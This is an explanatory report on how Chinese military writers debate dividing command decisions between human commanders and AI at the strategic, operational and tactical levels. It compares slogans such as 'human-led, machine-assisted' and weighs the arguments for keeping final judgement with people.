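# Human-led, machine-assisted decision-making in the PLA: who decides at each level of command

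## What are the PLA's levels of command, and where does AI enter a decision?

The People's Liberation Army (PLA) is the armed forces of the Chinese Communist Party. For most of the past decade, its officers and military academics have debated how much of a commander's work artificial intelligence (AI) should do. One common answer is "human-led, machine-assisted" (人主机辅), which means that people make the decisions with support from machines. Many of these writers would also divide the work by level of command, leaving judgements about the war and the campaign to people and giving machines many of the fast choices within a single fight. Following this argument requires some background on how the PLA organises command, what a command decision consists of, and how much an article by a Chinese officer can prove.

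### Three levels of war

Armed forces commonly divide their activities into three levels. The strategic level (战略) covers the whole war, and the tactical level (战术) covers a single engagement. The PLA calls the level between them the campaign (战役), a series of engagements that serve one larger aim. McCauley (2023) equates the campaign with what English-speaking militaries call the operational level.

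*PLA's Perception about the Impact of AI on Military Affairs*, by Iida, summarises a scheme that Yuan Yun and two colleagues at the Academy of Military Science, the PLA's own think tank, published in 2019. They class the timing of war and the control of mass-casualty weapons as strategic decisions, the assignment of tasks and resources as operational, and permission to launch an attack as tactical. In a blockade of an island, for example, the strategic decisions are when to begin and when to end it. The operational decision is which ships, aircraft and missile units will close which stretch of sea. At the tactical level, the captain of one destroyer decides whether to fire on an aircraft heading for the ship.

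The levels overlap. Yuan and colleagues list target selection under both the tactical and the operational level, which is reasonable because choosing which radars to destroy over a week is a different job from choosing which of two incoming aircraft to shoot first. Long-range precision strike has also blurred the boundaries between all three levels, according to the US Department of Defense's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China* (2025), because a small elite force can now hit targets far outside the immediate combat zone.

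### From the Central Military Commission to the unit

The Central Military Commission (CMC), the Party body that commands the PLA and is chaired by Xi Jinping, is at the top of the chain. *The Transformation of the Chinese People's Liberation Army into a 'World-class Military'*, a study by the Berlin research institute SWP, discusses the CMC under the military-strategic level and covers the operational and tactical levels separately.

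The present chain of command dates from reforms that began at the end of 2015. CNA's *The PLA's New Joint Doctrine* recounts that the PLA set up a Joint Staff Department under the CMC, replaced seven military regions with five joint theatre commands, and redrew command authority at the national and theatre levels. Under a Chinese formula translated in NIDS's *China Security Report 2022*, the CMC has overall charge, the theatres mainly run operations, and the services mainly build forces. For example, the navy trains a destroyer's crew, and the theatre command sends the ship to fight. Each theatre command is the highest joint operational headquarters in its "strategic direction", the part of China's surroundings for which it prepares. Orders pass from it through the theatre's army, navy and air force headquarters to formations, and then to units such as a ship or a missile battery.

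The levels of command therefore roughly match the headquarters, with the CMC making strategic decisions, the theatres operational ones and units tactical ones. Party committees work alongside commanders at every level, so "the commander" in PLA writing often means more than one person. The chain of command currently has gaps. Zhang Shengmin is the only member of the CMC besides Xi, as ABC News' *China elevates a military general to Politburo, seeks to strengthen party discipline* (2026) reported in late October. Lower down, acting or unconfirmed officers appear to fill many senior posts, according to observers quoted in Channel NewsAsia's *What China's new PLA leaders reveal about Xi's unfinished military rebuild* (2026).

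### Intelligentized warfare

"Intelligentized warfare" (智能化战争) is the PLA's term for war shaped by AI and autonomous systems. It follows "mechanized" war, in which armies win with materials and energy (tanks, ships and explosives), and "informatized" war, in which information becomes the critical resource and one side can paralyse the other's command system without destroying its forces. In 2018, Li Shijiang and two colleagues at the PLA's National Defense University defined it as warfare "supported primarily by AI technologies and methods", in Iida's translation. Chinese writers disagree about how new it is. Li's group compares it with the arrival of gunpowder and the steam engine, while Ren Zehua and Jing Bing of the Army Infantry College call it the highest form of informatized war. The government's 2015 defence white paper referred only to informatization. The next one, in 2019, placed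 intelligentized warfare "on the horizon", which made the term official but did not settle its meaning. *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare* (Pollpeter and Kerrigan, 2021) explores the concept through articles by Chinese writers and describes it as a future battlefield dominated by AI and autonomy.

### The steps of a decision

It is easier to see where AI enters a commander's decision when the decision is split into steps, and armies do this in different ways. *Command Post Automation* (Tunnell, 2023) quotes General John Murray, the first head of the US Army Futures Command, who listed sensing, understanding, deciding, acting and assessing. An article on precision strikes in PLA Daily (2021), the CMC's official newspaper, has a different sequence: find and identify the target, track it, strike it, and assess the effect. In that sequence, command and control is part of all four steps rather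 than a separate step.

Neither sequence separates drawing up options from choosing among them. That distinction matters most for AI, so the table below uses six steps. Its example is a theatre commander who wants to disable an enemy's air defences.

| Step | What happens | What a machine can do without authority |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Satellites, aircraft and units report what they detect | Merge the reports and sort the images |
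| Assessing | The staff work out what the enemy has and intends | Identify radars and estimate which ones matter most |
| Generating options | The staff draft several plans | Draft plans and simulate their results |
| Choosing | The commander picks a plan and accepts its risks | Rank the plans |
| Ordering | The staff turn the choice into orders | Write and route orders that match the choice |
| Executing | Units carry out the orders | Navigate and steer within limits that the orders set |

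Authority here means the right to have a choice carried out without anyone else's approval. A machine can do a lot of work in five of the six rows, and some in the other, without having any authority.

Human staff officers have always drafted plans without commanding, even when the commander adopts their plan. An article on staff training in PLA Daily (2023) describes their job as gathering information around the commander's key needs, screening and analysing it, listing important targets and making proposals, to give the commander a basis for deciding. The PLA's plans for wargaming software give it a similar role. The US Department of Defense describes a staff-led function that displays the results of different courses of action so that commanders can adjust their plans. It also describes the PLA's core operational concept, Multi-Domain Precision Warfare, as using AI to process and analyse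 large amounts of information quickly. This puts AI mostly in the first two rows of the table.

A machine gains authority when its choice triggers an order or action without needing anyone's approval. This is called delegation, in which a commander grants limited authority to a subordinate or a machine and can take it back.

The commander keeps full authority, but software that offers three plans has already discarded all the others, and a commander with ten minutes to spare will probably not look for a fourth. In practice, the software then does much of the deciding. Some PLA writers welcome a closer mixture of human and machine than the table allows for. Xu Chunlei and colleagues, whose 2020 article Iida reports, expect command systems to become an extension of the commander's brain rather than external tools. It would then be hard to separate generating options from choosing between them.

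### In, on and out of the loop

Three phrases describe a person's relationship to a machine that can act. A missile-defence battery illustrates the differences between them. Missile defence is also a point of debate, since Yuan and colleagues include it among the tasks for which machines should have command authority.

Suppose that the battery guards an airfield. Its radar picks up a missile 150 kilometres away, flying at 1.5 kilometres a second, so impact is 100 seconds off. The computer takes 20 seconds to confirm the track and work out an intercept. The interceptor has to leave the launcher at least 40 seconds before impact. That leaves 40 seconds in which a person could have a say. (The figures are invented, to make the arithmetic easy.)

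- **In the loop:** the machine cannot act until a person approves. The computer recommends a launch, and the operator has 40 seconds to press the button. If the operator does nothing, no interceptor flies.
- **On the loop:** the machine acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. The computer announces that it will launch, and the operator has 40 seconds to forbid it. If the operator does nothing, the interceptor flies.
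- **Out of the loop:** the machine acts without a person able to step in during the action. The computer launches as soon as it has its solution.

The hardware can be identical in all three cases. The first two differ only in what happens when the operator doesn't respond, which matters most when the operator is overloaded. If ten missiles arrive together, an operator judging them one at a time has four seconds for each. A battery with its operator in the loop will then tend to let missiles through, while one with its operator on the loop will tend to fire at things nobody has properly looked at, possibly including a friendly aircraft. If the time for a veto is shorter than a person's reaction time, the operator is out of the loop, even if official procedure provides for a veto.

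Even when humans are out of the loop, an officer has decided to switch the battery to automatic and set the sector of sky in which it may fire. This is also delegation, but the officer can withdraw the authority only after the engagement, not during it.

The labels also apply more to individual functions than to whole weapons. A battery may track targets with nobody in the loop, which hardly anyone objects to, but still need a person's approval to launch. A claim that a system "keeps humans in the loop" is not very informative unless we know which step the human controls.

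### What each kind of source can prove

Most of what outsiders know about PLA thinking on AI and command comes from articles by individual officers. These articles are far from the most authoritative texts, but they are usually the most specific. The texts that would settle the question are mostly secret.

The highest-ranking official policy is the CMC's military strategic guidelines, which set the general principles for the use of force. The US Department of Defense notes that the guidelines are not public and thinks the CMC probably began revising them in late 2022. Below them is the Joint Operations Outline, which the PLA issued on a trial basis in November 2020 as the capstone of its current doctrine, with dozens of subordinate texts to follow. The Outline covers command rights and responsibilities inside the theatre commands, so any rule on what a theatre commander may delegate to a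 machine would probably be there or in a text beneath it. The public material is more general and consists of white papers, Party Congress reports and stated goals, such as speeding up "intelligentization" by 2027. It shows that the leadership has adopted a term or a direction, but not who would approve a launch.

The National Defense University revised its teaching text, *Science of Military Strategy*, in 2020. China Brief's *What I Learned From the PLA's Latest Strategy Textbook* describes it as a core text for senior officers on planning and conducting war at the strategic level, with new material on intelligentization. The book is good evidence of what the PLA teaches future generals, but weaker evidence of what the CMC has ordered. The Academy of Military Science published its own *Science of Military Strategy* in 2013, so readers need to check the publisher as well as the title.

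An article in PLA Daily shows that the military's own newspaper considers a view fit to print. That carries some weight in a system that controls its press, but it falls well short of doctrine. The article on staff training ran on the paper's "Military Forum" page under a heading that means roughly "contending views", and the paper has published opposing views on AI. In January 2019, Li Minghai of the National Defense University wrote in PLA Daily that AI might one day make strategic decisions entirely without human involvement. Three months later, in the same newspaper, Yuan and colleagues insisted that people must keep the final say at the strategic level however good AI becomes. Iida reports both articles. It would be wrong to quote either one alone as "the PLA's position". A view that many authors repeat over several years is a better sign of what is orthodox.

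Journal papers are even less reliable as guides to policy. Some are by people outside the military. Wang Li, who wrote on military AI in *Science & Technology Review* in 2017, worked at an institute of China Electronics Technology Group, a state-owned company. Such papers can show what engineers think is feasible, or what they would like the PLA to buy.

Foreign analyses have no authority over the PLA, but a good one compares far more texts than a single reader could. It is only as authoritative as those texts. Pollpeter and Kerrigan rely on articles by Chinese writers, so their account cannot show what the CMC has decided. The US Department of Defense may know things it cannot cite, so outsiders can't easily check the claims it qualifies with "probably" or "likely". It also writes for Congress, which funds the forces meant to deter China. Iida draws largely on PLA Daily, so an officer's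 article there and Iida's summary of it should be counted as one piece of evidence.

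## What do the PLA's formulas say, and how do they differ?

PLA writers use several short phrases to describe how commanders and machines divide decision-making, and the phrases sound more alike in English translation than they are. They differ on which of the six steps of a decision the machine handles and on who makes the final decision, though some leave out the second point. They include both forecasts of how officers will work and rules for how they should.

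### "Human-led, machine-assisted"

The four characters in 人主机辅 mean person, principal, machine and auxiliary. The phrase ranks the person above the machine but does not specify which steps the machine performs. The word "auxiliary" fits both a staff officer who drafts plans and a gun crew that fires when ordered to.

It is unclear who coined the phrase, when it first appeared in a PLA text, or whether any official document uses it, and there is no dated PLA article to quote for it with confidence. Iida's survey of the debate does not include it among its examples of current terms. The phrase therefore works best as a label for a position that many PLA writers hold, which is much easier to document than the wording.

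That position goes back at least to 29 November 2017, when the Communist Party's news website published an article by Zhang Fengpo titled, in translation, "Military intelligence must highlight the role of people" ("intelligence" here means AI). Hsieh (2020) cites it in *共軍對智能化戰爭之認知與啟示*, a study of PLA thinking in a Taiwanese air force journal. Writing in PLA Daily in April 2019, Wang Ronghui of the Army Academy of Armored Forces called people the "arbiters, designers and commanders of warfare", in Iida's translation.

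The nearest official wording is looser. In July 2017, the State Council, China's cabinet, issued a national AI plan that called for AI to support command decision-making (Kania 2025, *Command Confrontation*). "Support" is close to "assist", but it doesn't specify who approves what, and the State Council does not command the PLA.

### "Human-machine collaborative decision-making"

Kania traces the PLA's debate over AI and the future of command to 2016, when AlphaGo, a program built by the AI company DeepMind, defeated leading human players at the board game Go. That August, the CMC's Joint Staff Department published a commentary urging the use of AI, big data and cloud computing in joint command. Liu Guozhi, then head of the CMC's Science and Technology Commission, predicted that a mixture of human and machine (人机混合) would become the highest form of intelligence. Kania dates his remark to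 2016, although the two reports she cites for it are from March and October 2017.

By 2019, several authors were writing about human-machine collaborative decision-making (人机协同决策). Iida (2020), in *人民解放軍から見た人工知能の軍事に対するインパクト*, found that PLA writers expected it to become the mainstream way of making decisions in intelligentized warfare, with human and machine complementing each other. In the same sentence, Iida describes AI as commanding and deciding alongside human officers, which goes beyond assisting them.

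In February 2019, Dong Jianmin argued in *China National Defense Daily* that human brains and senses cannot absorb large volumes of rapidly changing battlefield information, so a commander working alone will decide too late for the decision to be of much use. He proposed a support system that automatically prompts commanders to decide based on the latest analysis. The system would handle sensing and assessment and have some influence over when decisions are made, but the commander would still make them. A contributor to PLA Daily (2021) later made the complaint more harshly, calling decisions based only on commanders' experience "dull-witted and slow" (愚钝迟缓).

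Li Minghai, writing a month before Dong, used a similar idea very differently. He treated collaboration between human and machine as one arrangement among several, not as a guarantee that people would keep the final word. He divided "intelligentized decisions" into three types. In human-machine decisions, people make the high-level choices that call for some artistry and machines process the data. In "cloud brain" decisions, a network linking scattered units is central to gathering information and to command and control. In "neural network" decisions, he forecast, AI would make strategy without people.

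Other writers applied collaboration to a single step. A March 2021 PLA Daily article on precision strikes proposed combining machine analysis of intelligence with human judgement and experience to identify the enemy's key targets. This proposal covers only assessment, so it is compatible with almost any rule about who gives the order to fire.

Iida concluded that the prevailing idea was that humans and machines should complement each other, but that their division of roles was still disputed. Most writers still wanted people to have the final say at the higher levels, but he saw no consensus. Writers referred to both "joint" (共同) and "mixed" (混合) decisions, which he took as a sign of this disagreement. He expected the terms to converge once the PLA agreed on what it wanted.

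### "Human-machine fusion"

Fusion (融合) is a closer relationship than collaboration, because a fused human and machine no longer have separate tasks. Ren Zehua and Jing Bing wrote in PLA Daily in March 2018 that intelligentized warfare was heading towards the ultimate fusion of human and machine intelligence. In January 2020, in the same newspaper, Xu Chunlei and colleagues described a "command brain" (指挥大脑) that would extend the commander's own. They expected AI to be involved in every part of command and decision-making, which includes all six steps and leaves no obvious point at which a human makes the final decision.

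Zhao Xiangang and You Bitao argued in PLA Daily in July 2019 that the relationship between people and machines would change from "master-servant" to partnership. This is hard to reconcile with 人主机辅, which describes something much closer to master and servant. The Strategist's *China military watch* quotes another PLA Daily article, which predicted that future war would be "commonly guided and influenced by a human–machine duality". "Commonly" probably means "jointly" here, which would mean that humans and machines both guide the war.

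Chinese engineers use "fusion" even more loosely. *Human-Machine Fusion Intelligent Decision-Making*, a 2025 journal article, sorts fused decisions into human-led, machine-led and collaborative types. It lists military command as one application but does not appear to be a PLA text. Under its definition, a system could be labelled "human-machine fusion" (人机融合) even if the machine is in charge. The article also treats human-led and collaborative decisions as alternatives, whereas some PLA writers want decisions to be both.

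Analysts also disagree about how official any of this is. Mayer (2025), in *Codifying intelligentized warfare*, treats the National Defense University's 2020 edition of *Science of Military Strategy* as a doctrinal turn that made human-machine collaboration part of the PLA's path to faster and better decisions. Ben Noon and Chris Bassler are more cautious in *How Chinese Strategists Think AI Will Power a Military Leap Ahead*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSBA. When they wrote, the PLA had not adopted a definition of intelligentization or a formal plan for it, and they considered the theorists' writings "not authoritative". Their caution seems right for the formulas, because teaching human-machine collaboration does not settle who approves a strike. CNA (2021) surveyed 52 articles from Chinese official and military media and found the same vagueness. Most did not define intelligent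 warfare explicitly, and one way they described it was as "a combination of human and machine intelligence".

### The PLA Daily article of 31 December 2024

On 31 December 2024, PLA Daily published an article firmly in favor of human decision-making. English-speaking readers know it through a South China Morning Post report, which also ran in The Star as *China's military warns that AI cannot replace human decision-making on battlefield*. The headline attributes the warning to the whole military, and the report attributes the article's preferences to "the PLA", but the evidence for both is one newspaper article.

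The author prefers a model in which "humans plan and AI executes". Commanders develop the strategy and tactics, and AI carries them out with some human oversight. The author also wants machines to analyse data, offer insights and suggest actions, while "final decisions rest with human commanders". AI may also help with simulations and planning, so it would be used both before and after the commander decides.

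The author gives several reasons for keeping the choice with people:

- AI lacks self-awareness, so it cannot replace a human decision-maker.
- It works within limits that its algorithms set in advance, and its responses often lack originality. A human commander can adapt as the fight changes and exploit an enemy's weaknesses.
- It is a "black box", meaning that people cannot see how it reached an answer. A human decision at the end is a safeguard against its errors.
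- It can't reflect on its own actions and refine a plan in the light of them, as a commander can.
- It cannot take responsibility for what it decides.

The author adds that even advanced systems such as autonomous missile defence typically rely on a human operator for the final decision, so that someone is accountable. In 2019, Yuan and colleagues had proposed giving machines command authority over missile defence. The two articles give opposite impressions of the PLA's view of missile defence, but they don't strictly contradict each other, since Yuan's group was proposing a future arrangement and the later author was describing existing systems.

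The 2024 article also contains a tension, because carrying out a plan involves decisions. Suppose a commander approves a plan to destroy six radars and sends drones to do it, but the enemy has moved one radar next to a block of flats overnight. If the drone decides whether to fire, AI is executing the plan, but the commander hasn't made the final decision. If the drone has to ask, the commander makes that decision and AI only does the flying and aiming.

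To reconcile the two phrases, a reader could take "final decisions" to mean either the choice of plan, after which the machine may settle the details, or every use of force. "Humans plan and AI executes" fits the first reading more naturally, but the missile-defence example supports the second, because the operator there decides on the interception itself. The reported text doesn't make clear which the author meant, and weapons designed under one reading would be very different from those designed under the other.

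### "Humans lead, humans and machines collaborate"

The newest formula, 人是主导、人机协同 ("people are the leading factor, people and machines work together"), combines the two older ideas. Sun Ailong and Li Chaofan called it a principle for command in *保持积极态度和理性认识，在拥抱智能中有效驾驭智能*, published by China Military Online on 8 December 2026. They wrote that software may draft and compare plans but a person remains the last "gate". They put the formula in quotation marks, as if readers would already know it, but cited no order or regulation for it.

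Five days earlier, PLA Daily's *作战指挥素养何以应对算法挑战* (2026) divided the work between algorithms and people by ability. In its account, algorithms are good at fast calculation, recognising patterns and processing large amounts of information, while people understand complex situations and the nature of war, make value judgements and bear ultimate responsibility.

Fusion and human control both appear in PLA writing throughout this period, so the dates don't show a turn to fusion around 2020 and a later return to human control. Zhang Fengpo was stressing the role of people in 2017. In May 2020, a few months after Xu's group described the command brain, a contributor to PLA Daily (2020) warned that human supervision might weaken greatly or disappear, from the design of tactics up to strategic decisions. A clearer difference is that the texts from 2024 and 2026 are mostly about what commanders should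 do, while Dong and Xu mostly predicted what would happen.

The table compares the formulas by the six steps of a decision.

| Formula | Dated PLA text | Steps for the machine | Final word |
|---|---|---|---|
| 人主机辅, "human-led, machine-assisted" | None firmly established | Unspecified help | People |
| 人机协同决策, "human-machine collaborative decision-making" | Dong, February 2019 | Sensing and assessing, and prompting the commander to decide | The commander in Dong's version, but the phrase itself leaves it open |
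| 人机融合, "human-machine fusion" | Xu and colleagues, January 2020 | Involvement in all six | Unclear |
| "Humans plan, AI executes" (known from an English report) | PLA Daily, 31 December 2024 | Sensing, assessing, suggesting options, executing | Human commanders |
| 人是主导、人机协同, "humans lead, humans and machines collaborate" | Sun and Li, December 2026 | Sensing, generating and comparing options, some executing | The commander, as the last "gate" |

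### Does "assisted" cover execution?

"Machine-assisted" can mean that a machine only helps a commander decide, or that it also helps the commander fight, including by firing weapons on orders. PLA writers generally seem to use the broader meaning. In April 2023, a contributor to PLA Daily wanted uncrewed platforms to keep formation and evade threats automatically, and to carry out orders from crewed platforms "relatively autonomously" (相对自主地). The crewed platform gives the order, so the human still leads in some sense, but how much the human decides depends largely on how detailed the order is.

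*管窥智能化作战管理内在机理* (Zhang, Zhu and Chen, 2026) describes a system of "combat management" that starts from a commander's rough intent. A planning engine breaks the intent into subtasks and a sequence of actions, and adds firm limits such as boundaries on movement and zones of silence. The paper calls this "the intent is the plan" (意图即方案). The system then publishes the targets as a list of tasks, without assigning them to particular units. Each unit weighs its own condition, the effort of moving and its chances of survival, and compares its result with the others'. The most effective unit "claims" (认领) the task, and if the enemy destroys it, another takes its place. During the action, units can change their tactics within set bounds, and the system adjusts other units only when a local problem grows past a threshold.

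In terms of the six steps, the commander has made one broad choice, and machines have generated the plan, turned it into orders and begun to execute it. Yuan's group thought commanders might give AI part of their authority to assign tasks. In this newer scheme, the units divide the tasks among themselves.

People still have influence because they set the common scale of values and costs that the units apply. In an invented example, each aircraft scores a task as its chance of destroying the target times the target's value, minus its chance of being lost times its own value. The target is worth 100 and each aircraft 40. Aircraft A has an 80% chance of success and a 50% chance of being lost, so it scores 80 − 20 = 60. Aircraft B has a 60% chance of success and a 10% chance of being lost, so it scores 60 − 4 = 56, and A takes the task. If each aircraft is worth 60 instead, A scores 50 and B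 scores 54, so B goes. Whoever sets the value of an aircraft therefore decides how much risk to run with each crew or machine, perhaps months before the battle and without thinking of it as a command decision.

Here the commander can reasonably be said to lead by setting the goal and the limits, as a general does with trusted subordinates. "Human-led, machine-assisted" can describe both this arrangement and the very different model in which machines suggest actions and a commander decides on them.

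### Does approving a machine's plan count as leading?

PLA Daily carried Zhang's article on the same day as Sun and Li's, and the two are awkward to combine. If a person is the last gate, the plan has to wait for that person's approval. Zhang and colleagues include no such wait in their account of how intent becomes a plan. They present the shorter time between the commander's decision and the distribution of tasks as one of the system's benefits, and waiting for approval would use up some of the time saved.

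Even where a commander must approve a plan, the commander's involvement can vary. The commander may have shaped the plan from the start, or may first see it when the software presents it for approval. In both cases, the record will show that a human made the final decision. For approval to count as leading, the commander would at least need enough time and information to find a reason to refuse, and another option after refusing.

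Counting refusals would be of limited help to outsiders, because if a commander accepts 98 plans out of 100 unchanged, the software may have learned what this commander wants, or the commander may have stopped reading. *迈向人机共生时代*, a psychological study of collaborative decision-making by civilian researchers in China (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), lists the allocation of decision-making power among the field's open challenges, since the machine can end up with too much or too little. It lists trust separately, because people can rely on a machine's decisions too heavily or too lightly.

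Assigning responsibility to a commander doesn't settle who makes the decision either. Armies already hold commanders responsible for things they did not choose, such as a sentry's mistake. An officer could therefore bear the "ultimate responsibility" for a plan that software wrote and the officer approved after looking at it for a few seconds.

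## Why do PLA writers keep strategic and operational judgement with humans?

PLA writers give at least seven reasons for leaving major decisions to people. Some of these reasons rest on an ability that machines lack, such as originality, and will no longer hold if machines acquire it. Others hold that only a person has the right to decide or can answer for the decision, which is true however good the machine is. PLA Daily's article of 3 December 2026 on commanders' qualities uses both kinds of argument, basing its case for irreplaceable human wisdom on understanding as well as responsibility. Software might one day match a general's grasp of a complex situation, but improving it would not make it legally accountable for its decisions.

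### How common the view is

For CNA's 2021 study, the broadest survey of the debate, Pollpeter and Kerrigan read 52 articles from six Chinese outlets. The articles appeared between 18 October 2017, when Xi Jinping told the Party Congress that the PLA would speed up intelligentization, and 1 December 2020. PLA Daily published 69% of them, and writers at the Academy of Military Science wrote over a quarter.

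Most of the writers expected people to stay in command of autonomous systems, especially at the strategic level, but to have only limited control over machines at tactical levels. They considered planning and deciding when to start and stop fighting part of strategic command. A minority thought machines would eventually replace people completely, because future war would be too fast and complex for humans.

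The study gives no figure for "most". The closest it comes is reporting that 34 of the 52 articles discussed human-machine teaming, but an author can discuss teaming without putting the human in charge. The sample also ends two years before the release of ChatGPT, so the writers were judging much weaker AI than exists now. The footnote for an article advocating human control at every step of an autonomous weapon's decisions wrongly cites an essay about Chinese migrants, so readers can't trace the strictest position in the survey to its author.

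Some writers also appear in both the majority and the minority. Pollpeter and Kerrigan cite the same January 2019 article by Li Minghai for the view that machines cannot replace human ingenuity and for the forecast that neural networks will take people out of the loop. They cite Chai Shan's June 2019 PLA Daily article for the principle that people are the decisive factor in war, and also for a prediction that AI command systems will observe, orient, decide and act so quickly that they replace people. These writers may not be contradicting themselves, because the principle is less strict than it sounds.

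### People, not weapons, decide wars

Mao Zedong taught in *On Protracted War*, a series of lectures from 1938, that weapons matter in war but people decide the outcome. The Communists were then fighting a much better-armed Japanese army, and the idea has been part of the PLA's political education ever since.

Several writers in CNA's sample argue that victory will still depend on human qualities as militaries adopt AI. Ma Rongsheng argued in July 2019 that firm political beliefs, heroism and daring, along with better strategy and flexible tactics, would still let a weaker army beat a stronger one. That October, Li Xu drew the same lesson from the PLA's history and added that intelligent machines could neither imitate nor create such strategy. Yang Wang and Zuo Wentao wrote in PLA Daily in June 2020 that technology determines tactics but defeats an enemy only through human initiative.

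PLA Daily was still repeating this teaching in October 2026, when an article titled "Military rules before algorithms" (军规先于算法) argued that muskets, tanks and nuclear weapons changed war through organisation, tactics and command, and not through technology alone. Marxist authority can also support the other side. Three weeks later, another PLA Daily article opened with Friedrich Engels's remark that new military technology forces changes in how armies fight, often against their commanders' will.

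The teaching is a rather weak reason for keeping decisions with people, because people can be the decisive factor in war without making any decisions during a battle. Shi Xiaogang and He Lei, also in CNA's sample, defended the role of people by pointing out that intelligent weapons still need humans to invent, design, produce and manage them. Fu Wanjuan, Yang Wenzhe and Xu Chunlei wrote in January 2020 that people would influence AI weapons through software, data and the choice of goals, while the AI carried out the mission. An army whose engineers built the machines and then left them to fight would satisfy this version of the principle, which may be how Chai could hold both of his positions.

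The PLA also has an interest in teaching that humans should make these judgements, whether or not that is right. It has long claimed that political indoctrination and the will to fight give it advantages over richer opponents, and Pollpeter and Kerrigan note that widespread AI could make both matter less.

The case for human command can also be made without Mao. In *The Battle Is Won in the Decision, Not in the Data*, two American officers, Shackelford and Lilly (2026), also conclude that technology cannot replace judgement and that leaders must remain central to command.

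### Only a person can answer for a decision

The PLA Daily author who wrote in December 2024 wanted a human to make final decisions partly because AI cannot take responsibility for them. Liu Zhucheng and He Lijun gave a more everyday version of this argument in August 2026, when they described an exercise in a company of the 77th Group Army. Some soldiers had joked that if AI could command in battle, they wouldn't need a company commander. The company's Party branch responded with a role-play in which an AI system and the political instructor, Lin, each acted as commander.

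In the scenario, the company is infiltrating through mountains when exhausted soldiers ask for ten minutes' rest. The AI checks their physiological readings, finds that they have not reached their limits and orders them on. Lin gives them a few minutes and tells them about a famous forced march by Chinese troops in the Korean War. Most of the soldiers conclude that AI is useful for planning fire and routes, but that it will never comfort them or take responsibility in a crisis.

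The exercise is weak evidence about what AI can do, because the rules made the AI follow a preset algorithm that evidently accounted for the soldiers' physical condition but not their morale. A program that also tracked morale might well have ordered the same break. The soldiers' point about responsibility would hold even if the AI had made the better choice.

The need for accountability is a strong reason to keep judgement with humans if people should answer only for decisions they had a real chance to make differently. Without that premise, an army could meet the need by writing a rule that holds an officer responsible for a machine's choice. The writers in CNA's sample saw part of this difficulty, noting that accountability is hard to assign when many people have a hand in making and using a weapon, and when weapons differ in their degree of autonomy.

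### War has political ends

Wars are fought to change what another government or people will accept, so a military success can still fail politically. According to Pollpeter and Kerrigan, Li Dapeng and Ma Rongsheng both argued in 2019 that war would remain a conflict between people. Zhang Guangshan and Meng Guangteng summed up the practical conclusion in PLA Daily on 24 November 2026 as 人脑定性、机器定量, roughly "the human brain judges quality, the machine measures quantity". Machines would do the heavy analysis, leaving people free for strategic judgement, value trade-offs and creative thinking.

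An invented example shows why measurement alone cannot settle a value trade-off. Software offers a commander two plans for seizing an island:

- Plan A has a 70% chance of success and a 20% chance of bringing a third country into the war.
- Plan B has a 55% chance of success and a 5% chance of bringing that country in.

If success has a value of 100 and a wider war does harm of X, then Plan A, with a 70% chance of success and a 20% chance of a wider war, is worth 70 − 0.2X. Plan B, with chances of 55% and 5%, is worth 55 − 0.05X. The two are equal when X is 100, so Plan A is better if the harm of a wider war is smaller than the value of success, and Plan B is better if it is larger. Better software can make the four percentages more accurate, but X depends on what the country's leaders care about.

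A model might use the leaders' past decisions to estimate what they want, and it might do so very well. But it would still be estimating someone else's wishes, just as an aide who always knows what the minister wants is still not the minister. Progress in AI would therefore do about as little to weaken the political argument as it would to weaken the argument from responsibility.

This argument justifies less human control than its supporters may want, because leaders could fix X before the war and let a machine choose every plan by that number. The best reply is that people often don't know what they would sacrifice until they face a particular choice, and that X can change overnight when a city burns or an ally wavers. That is a reason for leaders to review major decisions as they arise, but a much weaker reason for them to approve each troop movement.

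### The art of war

Many PLA writers say that war is an art as well as a science, and that machines are good only at the science. Li Xu, who makes this argument most fully in CNA's sample, says human commanders are better at devising strategy, predicting the enemy, exploiting sudden opportunities, acting unpredictably and finding the "Achilles heel" of an intelligent weapon. A year earlier, Lu Zhisheng wrote in PLA Daily that automated command systems would supply information and contingency plans but would not replace commanders.

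Support for this argument has weakened in the PLA's own newspaper. Zhang and Meng reserve creative thinking for people, but later in the same article they write that a machine may completely contradict a commander's intuition or offer a plan the commander has never considered. They also say that the art of command is no longer the sudden insight of a few military geniuses, because systems can accumulate and improve it. If so, people and machines produce creative ideas together, and creativity is no clear reason to leave the final decision to the person.

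In a 2019 article that Pollpeter and Kerrigan cite on both sides of the debate, Li Minghai pointed to AlphaGo's defeat of the Go champion Lee Sedol and expected deep neural networks to become capable of strategic decisions.

However, success at Go doesn't show that a machine would make an original general. A Go program gets the result of every game it plays, so it can try thousands of unusual moves and keep the good ones. A commander may have to fight the battle to find out whether an unusual idea works.

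### Rare decisions and scarce data

An AI system that learns from examples needs many of them, and there are very few examples of a government starting a major war or a headquarters running a whole campaign. Pollpeter and Kerrigan don't list this among PLA writers' arguments for human command, but it follows from those writers' claims that data are the foundation of intelligent warfare and that AI performs badly in situations outside a specific range. China has especially few examples of its own. It last fought a large war in 1979, and its theatre commands, created in 2016, have never run one.

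PLA writers look to stored experience and simulation for an answer. Zhang and Meng describe a huge database of past conflicts, exercises and military operations other than war that a commander could quickly use to draw comparisons. Chang Chih-wei, writing in a Taiwanese navy journal, describes a shift in PLA wargaming towards data-driven models and contests between algorithms, using AI decision systems called 戰顱 ("war skull") and 先知 ("prophet").

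Simulation worked for AlphaGo because simulated games of Go follow the same rules as real ones, but a simulated war is only as good as its designers' assumptions. Designers can model a missile's flight accurately and a fleet's fuel consumption fairly well, but they have no comparable way to model whether a foreign president will back down. The shortage of data is therefore a serious problem for strategic decisions but a smaller one for operational planning, much of which is about distances, supplies and timing.

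The shortage affects people too. Hardly any serving Chinese general has commanded in a large war, so generals also rely on history, exercises and general knowledge. Language models are trained on much of the same history. The argument shows that nobody should be very confident about these decisions, but it doesn't show that a human will make them better.

### Uncertainty and deception

A PLA Daily article of 5 November 2026 argues that uncertainty persists in every link of the command chain in a better-hidden form, even though intelligent technology has made the battlefield much more transparent. Earlier that year, Zhu Yelei and Cai Chao warned in the same newspaper that a flood of information can create new kinds of fog. They wanted commanders to practise deciding on incomplete information, because those who wait for a clear picture will miss their opportunity.

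Zhang and Meng accept that war is uncertain but draw nearly the opposite conclusion, that uncertainty is a reason to use more AI. They want machines to estimate the probability of each enemy course of action, and commanders to spread their forces accordingly. They also want commanders to look for a plan that is good enough and adapts well, rather than the single best plan, which keeps changing as the enemy reacts.

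Uncertainty alone doesn't show which of these views is right, because that depends on whether humans or machines handle it better. A machine can weigh far more reports than a human staff can, which is an advantage when the reports are merely incomplete or muddled.

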